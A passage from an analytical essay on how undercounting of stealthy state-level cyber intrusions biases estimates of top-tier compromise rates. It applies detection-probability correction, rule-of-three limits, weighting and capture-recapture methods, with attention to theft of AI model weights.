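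The gap for fast16 was about 21 years. The toolset slightly altered the results of software for precise physical calculations. It also spread through the victim's network, so anyone who repeated a calculation on another computer there would probably get the same wrong answer. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judges that it was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that its operators used it against Iran.

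Defenders can have a copy of an attacker's tool without realising it. Pieces of the evidence about fast16 had been public for years before SentinelOne worked out what it was. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA files, including a list of other parties' tools that American operators might encounter. The entry for fast16 was a note that there was nothing to see and that operators should carry on. Somebody had also uploaded one of its main files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, nearly a decade before SentinelOne identified it. Even after that, only one of the service's scanning engines flagged the file, with limited confidence.

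These cases show that capable attackers can avoid recognition for years. Others are probably still doing so, since it would be surprising if one company's odd network traffic and another's search for Lua had exposed every toolset of this quality. But the cases can't show how common such success is, because nobody knows how many equally skilled operations defenders caught within a week, or how many crude ones they missed for a decade and then didn't find interesting enough to write about.

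SentinelOne identified the fast16 tool and three pieces of engineering software that it probably targeted, but no particular victim. So an analyst counting compromised organisations would still not know how many to add, or in which years.

### Harder searches and tips from outside

Top-tier operations tend to have important targets, which may search harder for intruders. If so, better defences could offset some of the attackers' advantage. In the example, tripling the top tier's monthly chance of discovery would raise the share of these intruders eventually caught from 5% to 14%. Raising it to 30%, the share for ordinary state operations, would require about eight times the original monthly chance.

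Skilled attackers can also avoid the places where defenders search hardest. fast16 normally checked for 18 security products before installing itself and gave up if it found any. The BRICKSTORM intruders put their backdoors on devices that cannot run the usual monitoring software. Extra monitoring on ordinary computers may keep such attackers away from those computers without making them easier to catch elsewhere. A different kind of search, of network traffic, exposed ProjectSauron.

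Tips from intelligence services are a stronger counterargument because they need not depend on the victim's defences. These services may also pay the most attention to the best foreign teams. Tips would then raise the probability of detection most for the attackers whom victims are least able to find.

The effect could be large. Suppose the 5% for the top tier counts only the compromises that victims and security companies find, and an intelligence service independently learns of a quarter of all top-tier compromises and warns the victims. Someone on the defending side would then know about 1 − 0.95 × 0.75, or about 29%, of top-tier compromises, almost the same share as for ordinary state operations. Few of these cases might become public, because intelligence services protect their sources and victims can stay silent.

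Outside warnings are common where attackers don't announce themselves. Kutscher reports that in 2025, outside parties other than the attacker alerted the victim in 37% of Mandiant's non-ransomware cases and 15% of its ransomware cases. These figures do not separate espionage from other intrusions, or warnings by intelligence services from warnings by security companies.

### What security companies publish

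The evidence that security companies prefer to publish high-end cases comes from 629 public reports by commercial companies and 71 by independent research centres, all from 2009 to 2018. *A tale of two cybers* argues that companies prefer these cases because they use the reports as advertising, and a researcher at one company confirmed in an interview that a case has to offer "something unique".

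Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed threats to civil society groups, and 22 made them the main subject. The reports on APT28 follow the same pattern. Civil society accounted for 21% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns, second only to governments, but just 15 of the 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned such targets. Only nine of the 57 mentioned its password-stealing emails. The study has no complete list of attacks to compare with the reports, so it cannot measure the bias exactly, and the independent centres have their own focus on civil society. Still, the commercial reports on APT28 leave out much of the group's known activity.

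A preference for publishing top-tier compromises could hide a large difference in discovery rates. Suppose defenders discover 60% of ordinary state compromises and only 10% of top-tier ones, and companies publish 10% of the ordinary discoveries and 60% of the top-tier ones. The public record would then include 6% of each. An analyst might conclude that skill made no difference to detection, although defenders were six times as likely to discover an ordinary operation.

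Selective publication also affects how skilled a group appears. If companies report APT28's advanced techniques and skip its simple emails, readers will overestimate how much skill the group usually applies. Some of the apparent link between powerful states and stealthy methods may come from this selection.

### Where the claim holds

The claim is strongest for how long intruders go undiscovered. State espionage goes unnoticed for much longer than ransomware, by months in Mandiant's cases, and Oppenheimer finds that the delay before publication also depends on whether the attacker is a state. Some of this comes from the purpose of the attack rather than from skill, but that hardly matters when comparing counts of criminals and spies, because the spies are harder to find either way.

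Defenders probably also discover a smaller share of state operations, though this is much less certain. The methods that delay discovery, such as hiding on unmonitored devices, give evidence more time to disappear, and some groups remove it themselves. No dataset of discovered intrusions can confirm that the share is smaller, because it leaves out the operations that were never discovered.

There is hardly any statistical evidence for the most important comparison, between OC4 and OC5, because Mandiant groups all espionage together and Oppenheimer groups all states together. The remaining evidence is a sound account of how extra resources make intruders stealthier, plus a few toolsets whose tier is uncertain. For example, ProjectSauron's estimated cost would fit within the OC4 budget of $10 million. It is reasonable to expect detection to fall from OC4 to OC5, but the sixfold fall in the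 invented example is an assumption, and intelligence tips could make the real fall much smaller.

Once an intrusion is discovered, greater attacker skill makes it harder to attribute but makes security companies more eager to publish it. Kaspersky calls attribution an "unsolvable problem" when the attackers are the most advanced. Victims and governments may prefer secrecy, as RAND's interviews suggest, and which preference prevails probably depends on who discovered the intrusion.

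## How far the observed record misstates the top-tier rate

If detection falls as attackers become more skilled, a count of known cases will underestimate the top tier more than any other. The size of the error is easy to derive. The ratio of the raw rate of known compromises to the true rate is:

(λ × p) ÷ λ = p

Because λ cancels, the proportional error is the same whether attacks are common or rare. In the invented example, the raw rate is 60% of the true rate for criminals but only 5% for the top tier, so the top tier's true rate is 20 times its raw rate.

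| Tier | True number | True share | Known, on average | Share of known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 40 | 74.1% | 24 | 88.2% |
| Ordinary state | 10 | 18.5% | 3 | 11.0% |
| Top tier | 4 | 7.4% | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| All | 54 | 100% | 27.2 | 100% |

The top tier's share of compromises falls from 7.4% to 0.7%. That is a tenfold error rather than a twentyfold one, because the record also omits about half of the other compromises. For any tier:

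share of known cases = true share × (the tier's p ÷ the average p)

The average detection probability in the example is 27.2 ÷ 54, or about 50%. Detecting every top-tier compromise would raise the average only to 57%. We could therefore have good evidence that defenders find half of all intruders and still know almost nothing about how many of the best intruders they find.

### Dividing by the detection probability

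An analyst who knows p can correct the error by dividing the known count by p. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) describes this as a simple way to allow for unreported cases of disease. However, the 0.2 known cases in the example are an average over many decades, and any single decade has a whole number of them. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, the top tier gives the following results.

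| Known top-tier cases in 1,000 firm-years | How often | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 20 |
| 2 or more | 2% | 40 or more |

The corrected numbers average 4, but no single decade's corrected number is close to 4. Their standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is the square root of 4 ÷ 0.05, or about 9. For criminals it is about 8, which matters much less because there are 40 criminal compromises.

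More data would help, but only slowly. To reduce the standard deviation to half the true number, the analyst would need 20,000 firm-years, enough to expect four known top-tier cases. That is 200 years of records from 100 firms.

The correction is also very sensitive to errors in p when p is small. Suppose the analyst's value could be wrong by three percentage points either way. For criminals, p would lie between 57% and 63%, and the corrected number between 38 and 42. For the top tier, p would lie between 2% and 8%, and the corrected number between 2.5 and 10, even if the analyst knew that the average number of known cases was exactly 0.2.

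### When there are no known cases

Dividing by p does not help in the 82% of decades without a known top-tier case, because zero divided by 5% is zero. The analyst can still ask how large the true number could be before a record with no cases would be surprising.

Doctors face this question when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues remind surgeons of the "rule of three". If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is larger than 30. For example, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death cannot rule out a death rate of 1%.

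The 3 comes from the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of events is m, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), which falls to 5% when m is about 3. The surgeon would notice a death, but a firm may not notice an intruder. If M is the expected number of compromises, the expected number of known ones is p × M, and the limit is the value of M at which:

e^(−p × M) = 0.05, so M ≈ 3 ÷ p

Physicists use the same formula when their instruments miss some events. Sutton (2009), in *Upper Limits from Counting Experiments with Multiple Pipelines*, derives it for gravitational-wave searches, where the 90% limit is 2.30 divided by the detection probability. *A study of photons at ultra high energy using Auger surface detector* (2016) instead multiplies the detector's exposure by its efficiency. By that method, 1,000 firm-years with a 5% chance of detection count as 50 firm-years with perfect detection.

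The limit for a record with no top-tier cases therefore depends heavily on the value of p that the analyst uses.

| Assumed detection probability | Upper 95% limit on top-tier compromises in 1,000 firm-years |
|---|---|
| 100% (every compromise becomes known) | 3 |
| 50% (the average for all tiers) | 6 |
| 5% (the top tier's own value) | 60 |

An analyst who assumes perfect detection gets an upper limit of 3, which is below the true number of 4. The same error would occur in every decade without a known case, which is 82% of decades, although the limit is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. Using the average detection rate of 50% raises the limit to 6, which happens to be high enough here. But if the true number were 10, 61% of decades would have no known case, and the limit of 6 would be too low in all of them.

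The limit of 60 is valid but not very informative. It means only that with more than 60 top-tier compromises, a record with no known cases would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not a best guess, and it exceeds the number of criminal compromises in the example.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who see "zero events" in a drug trial to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to reports of no known weight theft.

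Ecologists have studied how good detection must be before a count of zero becomes useful. At wind farms, searchers look for dead birds and bats, but scavengers remove some bodies and others fall outside the searched area, so the operators run experiments to measure the chance of finding a body. According to *Estimating Wind-Turbine Caused Bird and Bat Fatality when Zero Carcasses are Observed*, when that chance is below about 15%, the upper limit on deaths depends noticeably on the uncertainty in the measured chance and on the analyst's prior, meaning the probabilities they gave to different numbers of deaths before searching. Above about 45%, neither matters much. The criminal group's 60% is well above this range, and the top tier's 5% is well below it.

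Even priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. Suppose there are no known top-tier cases and p is 5%. A uniform prior, which treats all values of the expected number as equally plausible in advance, gives an average estimate of 20 compromises. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on small numbers and gives an average of 10. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends using real information about the event instead, and warns that deliberately cautious upper limits can backfire when they enter later calculations. A developer that treated the upper limit of 60 as the expected number of top-tier compromises would plan for 15 times the true number.

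### Quieter operations within the tier

The calculation so far uses the same detection probability for every top-tier compromise. If two of the four are conspicuous (a 9% chance of detection) and two are quiet (1%), as in the earlier example, the expected number of known cases is still 0.2, but most known cases are conspicuous ones.

Imagine an analyst who tries to measure p by rehearsing known top-tier intrusions at other firms and recording how often defenders notice. Each compromise enters this test with its own detection probability, so its contribution to the total is p × p, or p². Dividing the sum of the squares by the expected number of known cases gives the average detection probability among known cases:

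(2 × 0.09² + 2 × 0.01²) ÷ (2 × 0.09 + 2 × 0.01) = 0.0164 ÷ 0.20 = 0.082

With E for the average over all compromises in the tier, the general formula is:

average p among known cases = E[p²] ÷ E[p] = E[p] + variance of p ÷ E[p]

Because a variance cannot be negative, the average among known cases is never below the true average, and it is higher whenever operations differ. The analyst would measure 8.2% instead of 5%. Even with perfect data on the known count, the analyst would then estimate 0.2 ÷ 0.082, or 2.4 compromises, instead of 4.

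Statisticians call this size bias. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) introduces it with a passenger who arrives at a bus stop at a random time. The passenger is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one, so the gap they experience tends to be longer than average. The paper's general formulas also show that cases with no chance of selection disappear from the observed distribution. If half the top-tier compromises had a 10% chance of discovery and half had none, every known case would have had a 10% chance, and the analyst would estimate 2 compromises instead of 4.

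The breadth of an operation can have a similar effect. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) describes "visibility bias" in wildlife surveys, where observers notice larger groups of animals more easily. If each victim of an operation independently has a 5% chance of discovering it, the chance that at least one victim does so is 79% for an operation against 30 firms and 5% for an operation against one. Known top-tier operations will therefore tend to be broad. An operation to steal one developer's model weights could be much narrower, and so much less likely to be detected than the known operations suggest.

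### Giving rare cases more weight

If the analyst knows the detection probability p of each known case, inverse-probability weighting can correct for these differences. This method, which statisticians also use for patients who drop out of studies, counts each known case as 1/p cases. A compromise with probability p of being known then contributes 1/p with probability p, or 1 on average. In the example, a known conspicuous compromise counts as about 11, and a known quiet one as 100. Each type contributes 2 compromises on average, giving the correct total of 4.

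*Local Log-linear Models for Capture-Recapture* (2013) applies the Horvitz–Thompson estimator to populations of unknown size. The estimator requires detection probabilities only for the cases that appear in the data, which is an advantage when nobody can examine the others.

The drawback of weighting the two types separately is a much less stable estimate. The standard deviation rises from 9 to 15, and the quiet compromises cause about 90% of the variance. In 98% of decades no quiet compromise is known, so the estimate includes nothing for that half of the tier. In the other 2%, a single quiet case adds 100 to the estimate. *Semiparametric empirical likelihood inference for abundance from one-inflated capture-recapture data* (2025) also warns that estimators of this type are unstable when some detection probabilities are close to zero. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*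 (2014) notes that it is easy to construct cases where the variance is infinite.

Medical data show how much this can matter. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* uses weights to adjust for the fact that doctors measure certain blood markers in only some patients. For the heart marker CK-MB, the unequal weights left 4,608 episodes of care with about as much information as 1,363 equally weighted ones. Weighting raised the estimated positivity rate from 8.01% to 11.06%, but capping the most extreme weights lowered it to 8.61%. For another marker, BNP, 626 episodes had less than a 1% estimated chance of measurement, and doctors measured it in only three of them.

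Capping how much each case can count would make the intrusion analyst's estimate less variable but bring back some of the bias. If no case could count as more than 20, the standard deviation would fall from 15 to about 5.5, and the average estimate from 4 to 2.4.

An analyst could also estimate something narrower. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) discusses weighting that focuses on the part of a population where comparison is possible, which avoids extreme weights. An intrusion analyst could similarly estimate only the number of conspicuous top-tier compromises. That estimate might be sound, but a developer worried about its model weights also needs to know about the inconspicuous ones.

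Weighting also requires every p to be above zero. If one of the four top-tier compromises could never be discovered, the weighted estimate would approach 3 rather than 4 as the analyst added firm-years.

Large corrections can still work when researchers understand detection well. *Practical Bias Correction in Aerial Surveys of Large Mammals* tested aerial counts of wild horses against six herds of known size. The corrected estimates were accurate even when observers had a low chance of seeing each horse. But the researchers note that without independent knowledge of the herd sizes, the survey data could not have shown whether the correction had worked.

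### Criminals mistaken for top-tier states

The record can also overstate the top tier, if analysts wrongly attribute weaker attackers' compromises to it. Sutton's formula has a term for false events, such as noise in a detector. If b is the expected number of compromises wrongly recorded as top-tier, and M is again the true expected number:

expected top-tier count in the record = p × M + b

The example has 27 known compromises by criminals and ordinary state operations. If analysts mistake 1 in 50 of these for top-tier work, b is 0.54, and the top-tier count in the record averages 0.74. Misattributions make up almost three-quarters of that average, which is still far below the true number of 4. The average would exceed 4 only if analysts mistook more than 14% of the 27 compromises for top-tier work.

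Correcting for detection makes the problem much worse, because dividing by 5% multiplies the false cases by 20 along with the real ones. The uncorrected figure of 0.74 is too low, but dividing it by 5% gives 14.8, nearly four times the true number. The analyst should subtract b before dividing by p, but this requires knowing how often attributions are wrong.

Mistakes in the other direction will not cancel this out. If analysts also misjudge 1 in 50 known top-tier compromises, the record loses only 0.004 cases, because so few are known. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) describes a similar problem with surveys. If an event is rarer than false reports of it, no survey is large enough to estimate it accurately. In *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use*, the Harvard Injury Control Research Center uses this argument to explain survey estimates of millions of defensive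 gun uses a year in the United States, which it considers invalid.

It is unclear how often analysts wrongly place weaker attackers in the top tier. TalkTalk's description of its breach shows that victims have reasons to exaggerate, but investigators may be harder to fool. There is also a risk of the opposite error, since a top-tier team that successfully posed as a weaker group could have its operation recorded under that group's name. In 2019 the espionage group Turla was using an Iranian group's infrastructure and tools, and CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019) warned analysts that apparently Iranian activity might actually be Turla's.

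Many cases have no attribution. Google attributed 42 of the 90 zero-days it tracked as exploited in 2025, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. An analyst who divided the other 48 among the tiers in the same proportions would be assuming that skilled attackers are as easy to identify as everyone else. If investigators recognised only half of the detected top-tier compromises as top-tier, the effective detection probability would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the limit for a record with no top-tier cases would double to 120.

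### One campaign with many victims

The top-tier rate also depends on whether the analyst counts campaigns, zero-days or compromises. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes one extortion campaign in which the attackers used one or two zero-days in Oracle's business software to compromise many organisations, then emailed their executives. In contrast, some attacks on phones chained three or more zero-days to break into a single device.

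The compromise rate λ is defined here per firm, so counting every victim is correct. It would be a mistake to use that count as the number of top-tier operations or to treat the victims as independent evidence.

Suppose that top-tier compromises all come from campaigns that hit 40 of the 100 firms at once, and that these campaigns occur once a century on average. The average is still 4 compromises per decade. Suppose also that each campaign has a 5% chance of discovery, and that once one victim discovers it, all the others check and find it too. The average number of known compromises is still 0.2 per decade, but 99.5% of decades have none. In a decade with a discovery, the raw count is 40, ten times the long-run average, and dividing it by 5% gives 800 compromises, far too many for 100 firms in ten years.

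When discoveries are clustered, applying the rule of three to a record with no known cases limits the number of campaigns to about 60, but each campaign could have many victims.

### Changes in detection over time

An analyst might hope that trends are more reliable than levels, since an error that stays the same every year would cancel out. This works only if the detection probability stays the same. Between two periods:

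ratio of known counts = (ratio of true rates) × (ratio of detection probabilities)

The clearest example comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws and keeps a public list of zero-days that attackers have used. The list grew by 25 in 2020 and 58 in 2021. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, attributes most of the increase to better detection and disclosure. The number of people and organisations credited with reporting these flaws rose from 10 to 20, and software makers found 17 in their own products, up from 5. Apple and Google's Android team had also just begun to say in their security notices when attackers were using a flaw, and without those statements the public would probably not have known about 12 of the 58.

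If attackers used the same number of zero-days in both years, the chance that one became known must have risen by a factor of 2.3. If that chance only doubled, attackers' use rose by 16%. The counts fit either explanation. Stone argues persuasively that detection improved, using evidence about who was searching and what companies disclosed, but that evidence does not show how much of the increase came from attackers using more zero-days.

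Steady counts are equally ambiguous. Stone (2020) points out that if all defenders stopped searching, attackers would appear to have stopped using zero-days. One Google researcher received credit for about a third of the 2019 discoveries, so the count could have changed noticeably if he had worked on something else. Only one Android case appeared on the list between mid-2014 and the end of 2019, and researchers learned of it from documents rather than from captured attack code. Stone took this as a sign of poor detection, because attackers were paying high prices for ways into phones.

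Falling counts can also mislead. Charrier and colleagues report that browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days known from 2025, a marked decrease from 2021 and 2022. They think both that browser makers' security improvements are working and that attackers have become better at hiding, which may have reduced the number of cases observed.

For the top tier, even a modest improvement in detection could reverse the apparent trend. Suppose the true number of compromises in 1,000 firm-years falls from 4 to 2 while the detection probability rises from 5% to 15%. The average number of known cases then rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so an analyst with enough data to see the change would report a 50% increase in compromises even though the true number had halved.

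## What detected intrusions alone can and cannot establish

Dividing the top-tier count by the detection probability corrects it, but only if the analyst already knows that probability. The analyst cannot estimate it from known intrusions alone, however long the record.

In the invented example, the top tier's 4 compromises per 1,000 firm-years and 5% detection probability give 0.2 known cases on average. A rate of 0.4 compromises per 1,000 firm-years and a 50% detection probability would give the same average. Under the Poisson model, the mean determines the probability of every possible count, so any record is equally likely in both cases. With centuries of data, an analyst could learn that λ × p is 0.0002, but not whether λ is 0.004 or 0.0004.

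Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value under the stated assumptions. Here only the product λ × p is identified. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) plots how well different combinations of population size and detection probability fit a count of 100 observed individuals. The best fit is a population of 100 with nobody missed, but many larger populations with lower detection probabilities fit almost as well. An analyst who chose the best fit would always conclude that every intruder had been detected.

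Real records include dates as well as counts, and sometimes they show that several organisations discovered the same campaign. This extra information helps, though less than one might expect.

### Discovery against loss of traces

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, considered animals that can die of several causes. Researchers want to know how long an animal would live if only one of the causes existed, but they see only its age at death and what killed it. Tsiatis proved that a model with independent causes can reproduce any such data exactly, even if the causes are related, so a good fit is not evidence that the causes are independent.

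Discovery and the loss of an intruder's last traces compete in the same way. In the earlier example with dates for all 54 compromises, the monthly chance of discovery ranged from 12% for criminals to 1% for the top tier, and the combined monthly chance of discovery or loss of the traces was 20% in every tier. Now suppose instead that all 54 intruders are alike, each with a 10.1% chance of discovery and a 9.9% chance of losing the last traces each month. This simpler model gives the same expected numbers of discoveries and losses in every month, even though no group of intruders is especially hard to find. An analyst with unlimited dates but no tier labels could not tell which model was right.

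If traces lasted forever, the simple model would only slightly overestimate the share of intrusions that come to light within a year, at 72% instead of 69%. The error can be much larger. In one of Tsiatis's examples, the true chance of surviving the first cause alone until age t is e^(−0.1t), but assuming independence gives e^(−0.1t − 0.01t²). At age 10, these are 37% and 14%.

The analyst can set limits without assuming anything about how discovery and loss of traces are related. In the example, defenders discover 47% of the intrusions within twelve months, and another 46% lose their last traces. If those traces had survived, the share discovered within the year would have been between 47%, if defenders found none of the additional 46%, and 93%, if they found all of them. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which recorded characteristics of each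 case can remove the ambiguity in two standard families of models. But both the limits and these conditions require dates for the intruders who left unnoticed, which real analysts don't have.

### Several discoverers of the same campaigns

When several organisations search for the same campaigns, the overlap between their findings gives some information about what they all missed. Ecologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, when they mark and release animals and count how many marked animals turn up in the next catch. Suppose one security company finds 20 campaigns, another finds 16, and 8 are on both lists. The second company found 40% of the first company's campaigns. If it also found 40% of all campaigns, there were 16 ÷ 0.4 = 40 campaigns in total.

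This calculation assumes that the lists are not too closely related. *drpop* (2021), which describes software for such estimates, assumes that they are independent among cases with the same recorded characteristics. Attacker skill makes that doubtful, because a campaign that one company struggles to detect is probably hard for the other to detect too. Both lists will therefore tend to contain the clumsy campaigns and omit the stealthy ones, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low.

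Adding more discoverers does not solve the problem. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models can predict essentially identical data from populations of very different sizes. Link gave a particularly clear example in a reply to *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006).

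Applied to intrusions, the example has four discoverers who search independently for campaigns. In one version there are 256 campaigns. Each discoverer has a 25% chance of finding any of the 192 stealthier ones and a 75% chance of finding any of the other 64. In the other version there are 384 campaigns, and their chances vary continuously between 0 and 100%, with many close to zero. (They follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, with parameters 1/2 and 3/2.) The expected results are:

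| Number of discoverers who find the campaign | Two kinds of campaign | Continuous variation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84 | 84 |
| Two | 54 | 54 |
| Three | 36 | 36 |
| Four | 21 | 21 |
| None | 61 | 189 |
| All campaigns | 256 | 384 |

The known campaigns follow the same pattern in both versions, but the second has three times as many unknown ones.

Detected intrusions alone can fail to establish how many campaigns were missed, even when none was almost impossible to find. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives an example in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point. Two different distributions of capture probability produce identical data, but for every 100 animals caught, one implies 15 uncaught animals and the other 22.

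Another of Link's examples has five rounds of trapping. Two curves that researchers commonly use predict nearly the same shares of animals caught once, twice and so on, with differences of no more than about 0.1 percentage points. Yet for 100 animals caught, one curve implies that 83 were never caught and the other implies 156. Only an extremely large sample could distinguish the curves, and there are far fewer known top-tier campaigns than animals in a typical wildlife study.

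### Equal fits for different explanations of missing data

Data on known intrusions are often missing tier labels. In a hypothetical set of 100 known state intrusions, investigators classify 54 as ordinary and 6 as top-tier, and leave 40 unclassified. If they classify both tiers at the same rate, a tenth of the unclassified cases are also top-tier, for a total of 10. If they classify top-tier cases at half the rate of ordinary ones, the total is about 18. Both assumptions fit the observed counts exactly, so the counts alone cannot show which is correct.

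*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that any model in which the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself has a counterpart in which missingness depends only on observed values. The counterpart fits the observed data equally well because it differs from the original only in its predictions for the missing values. An analyst therefore cannot test in general whether skill affects which labels are missing. A test is possible within a particular family of models, but its result depends on assuming that the family is right.

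They illustrate this with a survey of 2,074 Slovenians, taken a month before the country voted on independence from Yugoslavia. The survey was used to estimate the share of people who would both attend and vote for independence, but many respondents answered "don't know". Nine models that treated the missing answers differently gave estimates from 74% to 89%. The estimate was 69.4% with every missing answer counted as a no, and 90.4% with every one counted as a yes. The actual figure was 88.5%, close to the 89.2% from a model based on the assumption that whether an answer was missing depended only on observed answers.

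That success does not carry over well to intrusion data, because intruders try to go unnoticed, whereas undecided voters were not trying to mislead the survey. The survey's upper limit also stayed below 100% because many people definitely said no, but a firm with no known compromise can rarely be sure that it had none. In the example of 1,000 firm-years, the same worst-case reasoning implies only that between 27 and all 1,000 of them contained a compromise.

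### What the replies to Link rescue

Holzmann and colleagues pointed out that population size is identified if the analyst assumes a particular family of distributions for the detection probabilities. For example, a model with a fixed number of kinds of campaign needs at least twice as many discoverers as kinds, and the beta family needs at least three discoverers. Models that assume a formula for how skill affects detection restore identification in a similar way.

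Link accepted the mathematics but thought it "not very reassuring". Both versions of his example meet these conditions, since four discoverers are enough for two kinds of campaign and for the beta family. An analyst who assumes either version will get a single answer, but cannot tell from the data which version to assume. Holzmann and colleagues had suggested that methods that don't specify a family might then be preferable. Link replied that these methods also rely on assumptions, which are just harder to see.

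Farcomeni and Tardella (2009) gave a different reply in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*. They noted that Link had considered only the pattern among the animals caught, and argued that including the random variation in the total number caught makes the population size identified. They called his conclusion somewhat overstated.

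Farcomeni and Tardella were more cautious in their later paper, *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2012). They simulated data from both versions of the example and chose whichever version fitted better. They chose correctly 76% of the time when the population was 256, but only 41% of the time when it was 384. Even this test compared two fully specified populations, whereas Link told them that if the population size is unknown, the method always favours the version with the higher overall detection probability, whatever the data. The 2012 paper shows that as the population grows, the method's estimate approaches the smallest population consistent with the pattern of discoveries, which may be well below the true one.

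That smallest population is still useful. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, considered Link too pessimistic in concluding that the known cases reveal essentially nothing about the unknown ones. The pattern in the known cases implies a lower limit but no upper limit, because any number of nearly undetectable cases could exist without visibly changing it. In the table above, at least 61 campaigns must have escaped all four discoverers, so 256 is a valid lower limit even if the true number is 384.

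Another option, proposed by Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, is to estimate only the number of individuals whose chance of detection exceeds a chosen threshold. They show that the expected squared error of a standard estimator is always finite for this group, though it can be infinite for the whole population. For top-tier compromises, however, the cases below the threshold may matter most.

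Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude from this debate that analysts who cannot find a suitable assumption for their data should not publish an estimate of population size. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) argues that the field still needs a general framework with a plausible and interpretable assumption. It therefore makes sense to examine what weaker assumptions can establish about the top tier.

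### A floor from easier attackers

An analyst may be unable to defend any particular detection probability for the top tier, yet still be confident that it is no higher than the one for ordinary state operations. This is enough for a lower limit:

top-tier λ ≥ known top-tier rate ÷ p for ordinary state operations

In the example, the floor is 0.2 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67 compromises per 1,000 firm-years. This floor is valid, but it is only a sixth of the true rate of 4, because the top tier's detection probability is a sixth of the 30% used. Using the criminals' detection probability of 60% would give a floor of 0.33. Assuming only that a probability cannot exceed 100% gives a floor equal to the raw rate of 0.2.

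The value for ordinary state operations cannot come from a list of known cases either, so the analyst needs another source for it. If that source gives a range, the top of the range is the safe choice, because too low a value would make the floor too high.

Chance also matters when there are few cases. A decade with one known top-tier compromise gives an estimated floor of 1 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.3 compromises, while a decade with none gives a floor of zero. But even if the expected number of known cases were only 0.05, about 5% of decades would have at least one. The 95% lower confidence limit for a decade with one known case is therefore 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.17 compromises.

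The assumption could fail in some records. If intelligence tips raised the top tier's detection probability to 45% while the figure for ordinary state operations stayed at 30%, the expected number of known top-tier cases would be 1.8. Dividing that by 30% would give a "floor" of 6, above the true number of 4. Publication can have the same effect, because p includes the chance that a discovered case enters the record, and security companies prefer to publish high-end cases. The assumption is safest for a record of everything that victims' own monitoring finds, published or not.

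### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao found a floor that does not require a detection probability from elsewhere. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture–Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, uses the number of individuals caught exactly once, f₁, and the number caught exactly twice, f₂:

estimated minimum population = known individuals + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

In an invented example, 30 campaigns are known, of which 18 had one independent discoverer, 6 had two and 6 had more. The formula gives 30 + 18² ÷ (2 × 6), or 57, so at least 27 campaigns seem to have gone undetected.

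To see why this works, suppose first that all campaigns are equally easy to find and that the number of discoverers of each follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. The chances of no, one and two discoverers are:

none = e^(−m), one = m × e^(−m), two = (m² ÷ 2) × e^(−m)

If the number of discoverers per campaign follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, the square of the chance of exactly one discoverer, divided by twice the chance of exactly two, equals e^(−m), the chance of none. When some campaigns are harder to find than others, the same calculation gives too small a number. For example, if 100 campaigns average one discoverer each and another 100 average 0.1, about 127 of them would have no discoverer, but the formula would estimate only 56. Unequal detectability makes an exact estimate impossible, but the formula's result can still serve as a lower bound.

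The Poisson model approximates a situation with many discoverers who each have a small chance of success. Mao gives a version for a known number of discoverers, T, that multiplies the estimated number of missed cases by (T − 1) ÷ T. If five discoverers found the 30 campaigns, the floor would be about 52 instead of 57.

Both figures estimate a lower bound, and they could be too high by chance. Chao's interval formula gives a 95% range of about 38 to 117 around the estimate of 57, so a cautious analyst would claim at least 38 campaigns. Chao tried the method on 14 sets of sightings of Edinburgh's 420 taxis. The estimates ranged from 253 to 691, and five exceeded 420.

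Chao's method relies on cases with two discoverers, which would be extremely rare for the top tier. Suppose the top tier's 5% detection probability comes from four independent discoverers with equal chances. Each then has about a 1.3% chance of finding a given compromise, and there is about a 0.1% chance that exactly two find it. At 4 compromises per 1,000 firm-years, an analyst would need more than 250,000 firm-years to expect one compromise with two discoverers. The bound is more practical for all state campaigns together, especially those with many victims, which give each discoverer several chances, but it cannot show how many of the missed campaigns were top-tier.

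### When one discovery affects the next

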